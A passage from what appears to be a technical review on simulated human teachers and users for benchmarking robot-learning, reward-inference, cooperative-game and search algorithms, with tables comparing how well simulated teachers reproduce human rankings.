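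### The timing rule can change the winner

Luo and colleagues' results depend heavily on these rules. Their algorithm, also called RLIF, penalizes the robot for whatever it did just before an intervention. They compared it with DAgger and HG-DAgger, which train the robot to imitate the expert's actions. The table gives average scores for a simulated hand that rotates a pen, where a near-optimal expert scores 100.

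| Algorithm | Interventions after bad actions | Random interventions |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | 77.8 | 35.1 |
| HG-DAgger | 54.0 | 37.7 |
| DAgger | 40.9 | 43.5 |

The order reverses completely. The scores in the last column are close enough that their order could be chance, but RLIF clearly lost its 24-point lead. On a two-legged walker, RLIF's large lead became a tie with HG-DAgger, and on a hopping robot the order stayed the same. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because in the first column RLIF's teacher reacted to differences in value, while the teacher for the other two algorithms reacted to differences between the robot's actions and the expert's.

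RLIF needs well-timed interventions because, if they come at random, it penalizes good actions as often as bad ones. A teacher who reliably intervenes after bad actions therefore suits it especially well. Korkmaz and Bıyık likewise simulated people using the intervention model built into their own algorithm, which came first or tied for first on every simulated task. In their experiments, imitation methods such as HG-DAgger were somewhat more successful than RLIF, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues found. The teachers may not be the reason, since the amount of training data also differed.

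### What eight people did

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded real interventions to find out which timing rule fits them. Eight people who already knew how to steer robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, including lifting an object and moving a can. The 24 training runs contained about 200,000 recorded steps, of which people controlled about 40,000. Participants watched the robot through two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. All runs used the learning algorithm HIL, which learns by trial and error from people's corrections combined with the robot's own experience.

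To judge the recorded behaviour, the researchers trained a strong reference policy and a value function for each task. The reward came only on success, so the value of a state depended on how many steps the best policy would still need to succeed.

**People reacted to lack of progress.** Just before interventions, the robot's current action was about as good, relative to the best one, as at other times. But interventions followed periods in which the value had levelled off or fallen, for every participant and task. The paper describes participants as stepping in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were also told to do this, the instruction would have encouraged the pattern.

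**Corrections were worse than demonstrations.** Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps to the goal after a person's action by the number after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for full demonstrations. During 83% of interventions, the robot approached the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and during 30% it ended up further away. Still, people's actions were better than the robot's in 52–70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

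**The trained policy's actions differed from people's corrections in the same states**, and the value function gave the policy's actions higher values. The researchers think people and robots often settled on different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right, because both succeeded about 70–80% of the time.

The last two findings depend heavily on the learned value function. It may undervalue strategies that the reference policy never used, which would make people's corrections look worse than they were.

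### The progress-based teacher

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the first finding into a timing model. Write V for the value of a state and k for the number of steps the teacher looks back. Then

$$P(\text{intervention at }t)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{stalled}} & \text{if } V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k})<\delta\\ p_{\text{other}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They set the two probabilities from the intervention rates in the log. For k and δ, they tried every horizon from 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair with the highest F1 score for predicting interventions. Accuracy would have been a poor target because people intervene so rarely that a model could score well by never predicting an intervention. They used k = 9 and δ = −0.158 for all tasks and participants, so the simulated people do not differ in patience.

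Because its threshold is negative, the fitted teacher doesn't quite match its description. If values follow the paper's formula, with a discount of 0.99 per step, a state 50 steps from success is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If the robot stands still for nine steps, the value changes by zero, which is above −0.158, so the teacher does not count the robot as stalled. To cross the threshold, the robot would have to go from 50 to just over 80 steps from success within nine steps, for example by dropping the can. The fitted teacher seems to react to setbacks more than to stalls, although learned values may not follow the formula exactly.

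The next table shows how well three timing models predicted interventions in held-out human data. The action-based model intervenes when the current action is bad, as in Luo and colleagues' rule, and the random model intervenes as often as people did. The F1 scores are calculated from the other two columns.

| Timing model | Human interventions it caught | Predicted interventions that were real | F1 |
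|---|---|---|---|
| Progress-based | 61% | 17.5% | 0.27 |
| Action-based | 45% | 11.4% | 0.18 |
| Random | 8% | 8.4% | 0.08 |

The progress-based model did best, but more than four in five of its predicted interventions were wrong. It predicted an intervention at about 29% of moments, while people intervened at about 8%. The researchers tuned k and δ on data they describe as held out, but they don't make clear whether the test used different data. Any overlap would probably have inflated the score only slightly, because they tuned just two numbers.

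For the second part of the teacher, they used a partly trained policy that succeeded 50–70% of the time instead of modeling people's actions, and drew the length of each intervention from the shorter three-quarters of human ones. This roughly matches the quality of people's corrections but does not reproduce their particular mistakes or strategies. All three simulated teachers used the same corrective policy, so comparing them tests only timing.

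### Six algorithms, four people

For the human ranking, four participants each supervised six algorithms on two of the three tasks, lifting and moving the can, for a total of 48 training runs. The table shows how each algorithm uses corrections.

| Algorithm | What it does with a correction |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates it |
| HIL | Adds it to the experience for reinforcement learning |
| RLIF | Penalizes the action that came before it |
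| BC+RL | Combines imitation with reinforcement learning |
| Q-OIL | As BC+RL, plus a small reward for the person's actions |
| Q-OIL without imitation | Keeps the small reward but drops the imitation |

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL to treat corrections as hints about where to explore, since people's actions are often poor but still informative. They trained all six algorithms again with each of the three simulated teachers and ranked the algorithms by final success rate.

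The algorithms ranked in the same order with the progress-based teacher as with people (Spearman correlation 1.0). Rankings with the action-based teacher and with random interventions matched the human ranking less closely. HG-DAgger ranked higher with the action-based teacher than with people, while HIL ranked higher with random interventions and lower with the action-based teacher.

### What a correlation of 1.0 can show

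With six algorithms, Spearman's correlation can take only a limited set of values. If d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks, the formula is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{6\,(6^2-1)} = 1-\frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

| Difference between the two orders | ρ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One pair of neighbours swapped | 0.94 |
| Two separate pairs of neighbours swapped | 0.89 |
| One algorithm moved by two places | 0.83 |
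| First and last swapped | −0.43 |

Swapping two adjacent algorithms in the ranking therefore lowers a perfect result to 0.94. A random order would have only a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human one, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But beating chance is a low standard, because any reasonable teacher should rank an algorithm that works above one that doesn't.

The human ranking is uncertain because it rests on eight runs per algorithm, from four people on two tasks. HIL and RLIF both failed to learn within the step limit, so their relative order may mean little. The two versions of Q-OIL may also be hard to separate. If both pairs were really tied and every other gap were large, four new people would reproduce the original ranking only about a quarter of the time. A simulated teacher can't be expected to match the original ranking more often than a new group of people would.

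The choice of algorithms also made the test easier. Two of the six are versions of the researchers' own method, Q-OIL, and a third, BC+RL, is Q-OIL with the extra reward set to zero. The other three are HG-DAgger, HIL and RLIF. Two of those failed, so a simulated teacher mainly has to reproduce HG-DAgger's lead over the other two. Q-OIL also grew out of the same analysis as the progress-based teacher, so a good result with that teacher alone would prove little, but Q-OIL also came first with real people, which is more convincing.

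The tuning data and the ranking data come from different runs. The eight participants in the first study supervised only HIL, with a fixed goal and a fixed starting position for the robot's gripper, while in the second study the robot's starting position varied. The fitted timing carried over to other algorithms, which is a point in its favour. But both ranking tasks were among the three used for tuning, so the test does not show whether the timing would also carry over to new tasks. The paper does not state whether any of the four people in the second study had taken part in the first.

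Each of the four people supervised 12 runs. Unless the researchers varied the order of the algorithms, practice or tiredness could have favoured those tested early or late.

The quality of the corrections also matters, and the simulated teacher is only loosely fitted to human data in this respect. Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated their simulations with corrective policies of different skill. Most algorithms reached a high success rate with perfect corrections, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest corrections. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern on the pen task, where RLIF beat HG-DAgger by 15 points with a skilled expert and by 36 with a very poor one. A benchmark that corrects the robot with a near-perfect policy would therefore overstate how well imitation works with real people.

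A fixed threshold may also be wrong when algorithms differ in skill. Wang and colleagues report from earlier work that people tend to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes the opposite in a simulated driving example, where a person left a proficient agent alone on a difficult curve because they trusted it to avoid a collision. Either effect would change how much help a good algorithm gets compared with a bad one. The progress-based teacher cannot reproduce either effect because it uses the same threshold for every robot.

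### Corrections in words

People also correct software agents, usually in writing. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies how an AI agent can remember such corrections, for example a request to delete temporary files before finishing. The simulated user is a language model given a written profile of one person's preferences. After each of the agent's responses, the simulated user decides whether to object and, if so, writes the correction. This teacher is prompted rather than trained on a log, but the researchers checked it against real corrections.

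The check used 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers, who made a correction in 357 and stayed silent in the other 433. The results are averages over the five researchers.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Real corrections at which the simulated user also objected | 95.3% |
| Simulated objections that matched a real correction | 86.4% |
| F1 for when to object | 0.906 |
| Silent moments at which it also stayed silent | 94.0% |
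| Real corrections whose underlying preference it recovered | 66.8% |

The simulated user's F1 score is not comparable with the progress-based teacher's much lower 0.27, because corrections were more common in the simulated user's test. They made up 45% of the moments there, since Zhou and colleagues matched them with a similar number of moments without corrections, while robot supervisors intervened at only 8% of moments. If the progress-based teacher kept its error rates in a sample with 45% interventions, its F1 would be about 0.63. If people corrected an agent at only 8% of moments, the share of the simulated user's objections that match a real one would fall to about 60%.

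The simulated user has a more serious weakness, which a high score for timing doesn't reveal. In about a third of the real corrections, it either stayed silent or raised a different issue from the one the person had in mind. An algorithm that learns lasting rules from such feedback would learn some that the person never asked for and miss others they wanted.

Zhou and colleagues used simulated users to compare five ways of carrying corrections over to later tasks, including having no memory at all. Their own method, TellOnce, broke the users' preferences least often with all three agent models on both benchmarks. The language model GPT-6 Luna both played the users and judged whether the agents had followed the users' preferences. TellOnce also uses GPT-6 Luna to check an agent's work before delivery, so it may partly have learned to satisfy this judge.

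The researchers did not repeat the comparison with real users. The largest differences would probably survive some errors in the simulation. With one agent model, for example, TellOnce broke a preference in 35% of test rounds on the ClawArena benchmark, compared with 74% for the next-best method. Smaller differences are less reliable. On travel planning with another model, the rates were 12.6% and 15.6%, and TellOnce's rate varied by more than that difference across the three simulated users.

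## What goes wrong when models cloned from human demonstrations stand in for people?

A clone is a program trained to copy people's recorded actions, and it tends to fail in situations that its data do not cover. Training with a clone can steer an algorithm toward those situations, because the clone's mistakes there can raise the algorithm's score. In a cooperative cooking game, the method that came eighth out of nine with real people had done at least as well as the winner when a clone played the human part. Errors in a human model also affect learners that infer rewards from demonstrations, although small errors usually do them little harm.

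### How cloning works, and where it fails

Behaviour cloning turns imitation into a prediction problem. The researcher records what people did in each state and trains a network π to give those actions high probabilities. For N recorded pairs of a state s and an action a, training minimizes

$$L(\pi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln \pi(a_n\mid s_n)$$

Cloning a model from human demonstrations requires no reward function and no theory of why people act as they do. Researchers use the term "human proxy" for a clone that replaces people in an experiment.

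A clone is trained only on the states in the recorded demonstrations. Someone who plays well rarely gets stuck in a corner, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of one, and the clone has little basis for predicting what a person would do there. It will reach such states anyway because its errors add up. If it makes a move that no person would make at 1% of steps, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without such a move, and a 2% chance of getting through 400. After the first error, it may face a state that doesn't appear in the recordings, where further errors are more likely.

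A clone can have a low prediction loss and still play badly. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained clones on a simulated person's games of Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup together. Real players wait at about 55% of steps because the game runs so fast, so a clone can lower its loss by giving too much probability to waiting. An ordinary clone did this and never delivered a soup in any of the five test kitchens. A second clone, initialized with the weights of a near-optimal player, had almost the same loss, but its score was much closer to the simulated person's. The test was harder than usual because the clones had only 20 training games, each in a different kitchen, and received the full game state instead of the 66 hand-picked features common in earlier work.

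Cloning also mixes the habits of different people. If half the players walk clockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen and half walk anticlockwise, a clone whose actions depend only on the current state may pick a new direction at every step and move back and forth in a way no person would.

### Overcooked and its human proxies

In the game Overcooked, two players share a reward for delivering soups. To make and deliver one, they put three onions in a pot, cook them, fetch a dish and carry the soup to a counter. Researchers use the game to compare ways of training an agent to work with unfamiliar partners. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for such comparisons, describes human proxies as the most widely used test partners.

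These proxies learn from very few games. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the public 2019 log of human pairs in five kitchens and divided it.

| Kitchen | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 14 | 5 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit | 13 | 5 |
| Cramped Room | 14 | 5 |
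| Forced Coordination | 9 | 3 |

One clone per kitchen was trained on each set, and the test clone was used only for scoring. A game lasts about 1,200 steps, so there are thousands of recorded actions. But each game has only two players, so a test clone represents at most ten people, and at most six in Forced Coordination.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) plotted the paths of people and such clones in three of these kitchens and found that the clones' paths did not cover all of the human ones. It concludes that results with clones are not enough for a comprehensive comparison of methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), clones did far worse on a set of robustness tests than agents with a built-in "theory of mind".

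Human partners also change as they play. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tested AI partners with 80 people, about half of them new to the game Overcooked, and the participants' scores rose over the session. A clone with fixed weights does not improve with practice, and if it considers only the current state, it also can't respond to what its partner did earlier in the game.

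### High scores with the proxy, low scores with people

The obvious way to use human data in Overcooked is PPO-BC, which trains an agent by reinforcement learning with a clone as its partner. The agent earns more reward the better it exploits the clone's habits, including habits that no person has. Yang and colleagues describe how this gives the agent an incentive to explore states unlike those in games between people, and the clone is least reliable in such states.

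Using a separate clone for testing does not solve the problem. The two clones learn from different games, but they have the same kind of network and little data, so they probably share many faults. A cook that has learned to exploit these faults in one clone can exploit them in the other. Liang and colleagues warn that PPO-BC can easily exploit the proxy test in a way that does not reflect its performance with people. They therefore left methods trained on human data out of their main automatic comparison and relied on human players to judge them.

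GAMMA replaces the single clone with a generator of partners. A network compresses each recorded game into 16 numbers that describe a player's style. To create a new partner, the program draws 16 numbers and keeps them for the whole game, so a partner that walks clockwise continues to do so. The generator can learn from human games or from games between simulated players. A version called GAMMA-HA uses both and draws its partners from the region of styles where the human players lie.

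The human test covered two kitchens. Counter Circuit comes from the original game, and Multi-strategy Counter adds tomato soup, so a wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. The table gives the average score with people and the rank in brackets. FCP, CoMeDi and MEP are earlier methods for creating varied groups of simulated partners.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26.2 (9) | 34.4 (8) |
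| FCP with GAMMA | 57.9 (6) | 65.4 (5) |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 (7) | 27.1 (9) |
| CoMeDi with GAMMA | 72.2 (4) | 34.7 (7) |
| MEP | 76.2 (3) | 64.0 (6) |
| MEP with GAMMA | 81.1 (2) | 88.3 (2) |
| PPO-BC | 53.5 (8) | 85.3 (3) |
| PPO-BC with GAMMA | 59.7 (5) | 77.5 (4) |
| GAMMA-HA | 91.1 (1) | 93.1 (1) |

The results with the proxy appear only as learning curves, without exact scores. On Counter Circuit, GAMMA-HA learned faster than PPO-BC with the proxy but finished no higher. With people, GAMMA-HA scored 70% more than PPO-BC, and it ranks first while PPO-BC ranks eighth. A researcher who had only the proxy results would have had no reason to prefer GAMMA-HA's final cook. One participant complained that the PPO-BC cook "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed".

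On Multi-strategy Counter, the two tests don't clearly disagree. With people, GAMMA-HA led PPO-BC by only 8 points, which was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.43). The human rankings in the two kitchens also differ considerably (Spearman correlation 0.58, calculated from the table), so a proxy that matched one kitchen's ranking perfectly would still predict the other's poorly.

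The proxy's results matched people's more closely for methods that had never trained with a clone. Adding GAMMA to FCP, CoMeDi or MEP gave equal or better results with the proxy in every kitchen, and it raised the scores with people in all six comparisons, five of them significantly. The method from Zhang, Liang and colleagues also came first both with proxies, averaged over the five original kitchens, and with 73 people in two of those kitchens. None of the six methods in their human test had trained with a clone. The two papers come from overlapping teams, but together they suggest that it is safer to compare methods using a proxy when none of them has trained with something like it.

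A more flexible human model may not fix the problem. When its generator learned only from human games, GAMMA scored higher than PPO-BC in Counter Circuit (59.7 against 53.5) but lower in Multi-strategy Counter (77.5 against 85.3), though the second difference was not significant. Each kitchen had only 20 to 50 recorded human games, which may be too few for a network to learn the full range of human styles.

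### When a learner chooses its own questions

A neural network teacher fitted to logged human labels runs a similar risk when the learner chooses its own questions, because the learner often asks about behaviour unlike any it has asked about before.

Suppose a researcher fits a neural network teacher to human feedback on clips of robots walking and falling. During a benchmark run, one robot starts sliding along on its back. The feedback data has no clips of sliding, and the network happens to rate it highly. The reward model learns this mistake, so the robot slides more often, and more of the next clips the teacher labels show sliding. A person would probably reject the first such clip, which would correct the mistake early, but the fitted teacher rates sliding highly every time, so each new batch of labels reinforces the error.

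If the benchmark scores agents by a ground-truth reward, an algorithm that explores widely loses points it might have kept with human teachers. The same algorithm gains points if the fitted network also supplies the scores. An algorithm that learns from a fixed set of clips stays closer to the logged data, so its score changes less in either case.

This argument is an inference from the cooking game. Nobody seems to have measured how much a learner's questions differ from the data used to fit the teacher, or how much worse the teacher's labels get as a result. The risk is smaller for a teacher that keeps the ground-truth reward and fits only β and a mistake rate, although its error rate may still be wrong for clips that people find unusually easy or confusing.

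### Does a small error in the human model ruin the inferred reward?

A learner that infers a reward from demonstrations also relies on a human model, usually the Boltzmann formula. It looks for the reward under which that model makes the person's actions most probable. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how far a wrong model can lead this search astray. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's policy π* and the model:

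$$D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{model}})=\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{model}}(a\mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies match. If a person always takes the same action, the divergence is 0.69 when the model gives that action a 50% probability and 4.6 when the model gives it 1%.

In the worst case, a small error in the model of a person leads to a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any model, there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half its largest possible value.

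In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the learner uses that choice to infer an unknown parameter θ, which also lies between 0 and 1. High numbers earn more reward when θ is near 1, and low numbers earn more when it is near 0. The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is about 1. But θ is actually almost 0, and in that case this person overrates a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. The learner's estimate is as wrong as it could be, even though its model of the person is nearly accurate. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person chooses a number inside it less than once in 1,000 times, and the KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions is only about 0.006.

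**On average, the error has a ceiling.** Hong and colleagues' second result assumes that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the value of a goal makes someone less likely to turn left, raising it further can't make them more likely to turn left again. Under this assumption, the inferred parameters satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_{\text{inferred}}-\theta_{\text{true}}\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{model}})\big]$$

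Here c measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their best value. With plenty of data, the learner can gain at most the KL divergence in average log-likelihood by choosing another reward over the true one. Log-concavity means that a reward at distance d from the learner's best fit has a log-likelihood at least cd²/2 lower. So if the true reward is at distance d from the best fit, cd²/2 cannot exceed the divergence.

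The ceiling on the squared distance is proportional to the divergence, so the distance itself can grow faster while the divergence is small. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows a distance of up to 0.2, and a divergence of 0.08 allows up to 0.4.

The two results are compatible because they concern different situations. In the first, an adversary sees the demonstrations and then invents a person with a quirk at exactly those actions. In the second, the person is fixed beforehand and the error is averaged over the demonstrations they might give, so a choice that almost never happens adds almost nothing to the error. Log-concavity also rules out sudden spikes like the one in the example, but it can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

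Even when the assumption holds, the ceiling may be too high to be useful. Hong and colleagues use the difference in discount factors to derive a limit on the divergence for a myopic person, who gives too little weight to future rewards. In a grid with five actions and a top reward of 3, the limit is 1,200 for a person who discounts at 0.90 instead of 0.98. But the learner there considers only rewards from 1 to 4, so the squared error could never exceed 9.

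In experiments, Hong and colleagues simulated people who misjudged the effects of their actions, acted myopically or were still learning the task. Small errors in the human model consistently came with small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to reach a landing pad. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's location. Hong and colleagues started with a near-optimal pilot as the human model and made it more human in steps, and the learner's estimate of the location improved as they did.

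The "real" human in this test was a clone trained on the ten players' flights. The improved models were mixtures of the near-optimal pilot and that clone, so each step was certain to bring the model closer to the correct one. Researchers who refine a model of actual people have no such guarantee. Hong and colleagues also tested a variant that is closer to changing a benchmark's teacher, in which they kept the learner's model fixed and made the demonstrator more human. The reward error again stayed small when the divergence was small.

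### The cost of assuming the wrong kind of bias

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) examined large model errors by simulating demonstrators who were myopic, overoptimistic, loss-averse or biased in other ways. The learner sometimes knew the correct bias and sometimes assumed that the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward.

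In randomly generated tasks, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt the learner's estimates far more than the demonstrator's bias did. Switching from one bias to another made a modest difference as long as the learner modeled the bias correctly. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, its estimates could be worse than with no demonstrations. For example, with 64 possible rewards, a learner with no demonstrations gives each a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.2. A learner that misinterprets the demonstrations and gives the true reward a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a log loss of 6.9.

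A small grid of ice and holes shows how this happens. Suppose a reward worth 1 lies close to the demonstrator, at the bottom, and a reward worth 4 lies further away, at the top. A myopic person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the top reward and walks to the bottom one. A Boltzmann-rational person would take this route only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. The learner therefore infers that the two rewards are about equal or that the bottom one is better, and more demonstrations of the same kind make it more certain.

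This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' ceiling. A Boltzmann model with β = 10 can give a very low probability to a route that the myopic person takes almost every time, so the divergence is large and the ceiling on the error is high. Some of the damage may also come from keeping β fixed. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β removed much of the damage for demonstrators with a similar bias, but Chan and colleagues did not try fitting it.

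The same myopia can help a learner that models it correctly. In another case on the grid, a rational person always makes a detour to a far reward worth 4, whether a nearer one is worth 1 or nothing. A myopic person goes to the nearer one only if it is worth something, which reveals its value. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a demonstrator who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all of them, so the learner gained almost no information (0.004 of a possible 1.39). It gained 0.70 from a demonstrator who planned three steps ahead.

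A benchmark whose demonstrators follow the Boltzmann formula hides this problem, because any learner that assumes the formula has the right human model. Learners that allow for other biases gain no advantage from doing so. A demonstrator fitted to human data could change which kind of learner scores higher, but neither Hong and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues tested this.

Such a demonstrator may not have to be exact. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It did so even when it modelled myopia as steep discounting but the demonstrator actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

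## How should a fitted teacher be tested before its rankings are trusted?

Researchers should test whether a fitted teacher ranks algorithms as people would, because a teacher can imitate people well and still rank algorithms badly. The clearest evidence comes from search-engine research, where two simulated users were equally hard to tell from real ones but differed completely in how well they ranked search systems. For robots, a careful researcher would check the teacher's predictions on new people and new algorithms, repeat the ranking with other teachers that fit the same data, and use human labels to settle any results still in doubt.

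### Acting like people and ranking like people

Researchers comparing search engines face much the same problem as those comparing reward-learning algorithms. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, point out that nobody can repeat a study with real users exactly, because even the same person learns from the first session and behaves differently in the second. A simulated user can test every system under the same conditions, including systems that don't exist yet.

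Zerhoudi (2026), in *SIMEVAL-IR*, separates two goals for such a simulator. Behavioural realism means that it acts like real users, and tester reliability means that it ranks systems correctly. He measured both for four simulated users:

- The position-based user is more likely to click a result if it is relevant and near the top of the list.
- The cascade user reads down the list and may stop once satisfied.
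- The rank-only user clicks high results more often than low ones, whatever they contain.
- The chatbot-style user looks further down the list, stays longer on each page and writes wordy follow-up queries. It is a set of hand-written rules, not an actual language model.

To measure realism, Zerhoudi trained a classifier to tell real search sessions from simulated ones. Its score, the AUC, is 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly. To measure reliability, he had each simulated user rank ten search systems and compared that ranking with one based on relevance judgments, which are records of which documents answer which query. The table shows results for two logs of real searches.

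| Simulated user | TREC log: AUC | TREC log: Kendall's τ | AOL log: AUC | AOL log: Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Cascade | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Rank-only | 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Chatbot-style | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

On the TREC log, the chatbot-style simulated user was the easiest to tell from people, but it ranked the systems best (τ = 0.956). On the AOL log, the position-based and rank-only users were about equally easy for the classifier to tell from people, but only the position-based user ranked the systems usefully. The rank-only user ignores relevance, so its clicks contain almost no information about which system found better documents. A simulated robot teacher could fail in the same way if it matched how often people declare ties and contradict themselves but preferred the wrong clips.

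Zerhoudi then ran each simulated user six times on each log, which gave 48 cases. The classifier's score had almost no relation to ranking agreement (r = 0.09). A simpler measure, the difference in how far down the list real and simulated users clicked, was more closely related. Larger differences went with worse rankings (r = −0.43), but they explained only about 18% of the variation in ranking agreement. The 48 cases also cover just eight combinations of simulator and log, so they are weaker evidence than 48 independent cases would be. On the TREC log alone, the correlation was not significant, and the chatbot-style user had both the largest mismatch in click depth and the best ranking. A mismatch in click depth can therefore serve as a warning sign, but checking it can't replace a test of the rankings.

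The ranking test was artificial. Zerhoudi made the ten systems by mixing true relevance with different amounts of random noise, whereas real search systems have different strengths and weaknesses. His reference ranking came from relevance judgments, not live users. Balog and Zhai describe evaluation with such judgments as a simple form of user simulation. The three simulated users that respond to relevance also seem to have used the same judgments, which would make agreement easier to reach.

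### Close contests and absolute scores

Two rankings can agree well overall but poorly on the algorithms a researcher most needs to compare. In *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026), a language model played a person talking to a search assistant and judged the passages the assistant returned. The resulting ranking of fourteen search systems agreed fairly well with one based on official relevance judgments (τ = 0.65, or 75 of the 91 pairs in the same order).

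Among the six systems closest in quality in the 2023 data, agreement fell to 0.33, with 10 of 15 pairs in the same order, which could easily be chance (p = 0.47). Among the six closest in the 2024 data, it was 0.87, with 14 of 15 pairs in the same order. A simulator that ranks similar systems well in one collection may therefore rank them poorly in the next. The simulator also placed one system tenth of fourteen when the official judgments placed it third. AlpacaFarm's correlation of 0.98 has a similar weakness, since it includes systems of very different quality.

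Zerhoudi and colleagues also made their simulated user more realistic by training it on real users' messages. A classifier could then no longer tell its messages from real ones (the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.45). The ranking of systems did not change, but it could not have, because a separate relevance judge produced it without using these messages.

Training the simulator corrected the estimates of how well search worked for users. On the 2024 questions, real users' queries scored an average of 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained simulator's queries scored 0.136 higher than real users' queries. The trained simulator's queries scored 0.014 higher, a gap from real users that could be due to chance. When a real user's query found nothing relevant, the untrained simulator's query still found something 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the trained one.

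In reward learning, a benchmark might rank two algorithms correctly but badly underestimate how many human labels each needs to train a robot to walk. A more realistic simulated teacher could correct that estimate even if the ranking stayed the same.

### Teachers that share an error

If several simulated teachers produce the same ranking, they may all be right or all be making the same mistake. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured shared errors in survey research by having six language models from four families answer 60 questions as if they were people from 12 countries, then comparing their answers with those of real respondents.

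All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Disagreement between models can't reveal these shared errors, because they move every model's answer in the same direction. About 65% of the shared variance came from errors that were also the same in every country, which cancelled out in comparisons between two countries, but the rest did not.

An error that lowers every algorithm's score equally does not change their ranking. But if several fitted teachers all keep a ground-truth reward that ignores whether a simulated ant has flipped over, they will all favour an algorithm that produces flipped ants near the goal, and their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is.

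Disagreement between models can still help researchers decide which questions to pay people to answer. Zerhoudi simulated sending people the 20% of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, the share with an error of more than ten percentage points fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. Errors of that size were therefore still common where the models disagreed less.

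These were single survey answers, and Zerhoudi warns that interactive tasks need separate evidence. He also led the two search studies, so the three studies don't provide independent support. However, on the emotional-support benchmark EIBench, two simulators similarly agreed with each other more than either agreed with people.

### When the teacher and the learner use the same formula

A benchmark is circular if its teacher chooses labels by the same formula that one of the competing algorithms assumes. That algorithm then has a perfect model of its teacher, an advantage it may not have with people. If every algorithm assumes that formula, they all benefit and the ranking may not change much. The problem is greatest when the algorithms differ in what they assume about people.

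In one simulation, Knox and colleagues deliberately made the test circular by labeling each learner's data with a teacher that followed the learner's own model. The regret learner did better with every amount of data, but it lost its lead when the return model supplied the labels, so their tests on human answers are more informative. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the opposite mismatch, in which people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by return.

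The test remains circular even when the teacher is fitted to human data. A Boltzmann-rational teacher with a fitted β follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a learner that assumes this formula keeps its advantage. The Gemini-based teacher in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* has the same problem despite its size, because it also makes its choices with that formula.

A researcher can check for this problem by repeating the ranking with teachers from other model families that fit the human data about equally well. In the earlier example, people chose the better clip in 80% of pairs with a return gap of 1 and 90% of pairs with a gap of 4. SimTeacher fits these figures with β = 1.95 and a 10% mistake rate. A teacher that makes no random mistakes, and whose choices depend on the cube root of the gap, fits them just as well with β = 1.39.

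| Return gap | Teacher with a mistake rate | Cube-root teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% correct | 66% correct |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 97% |

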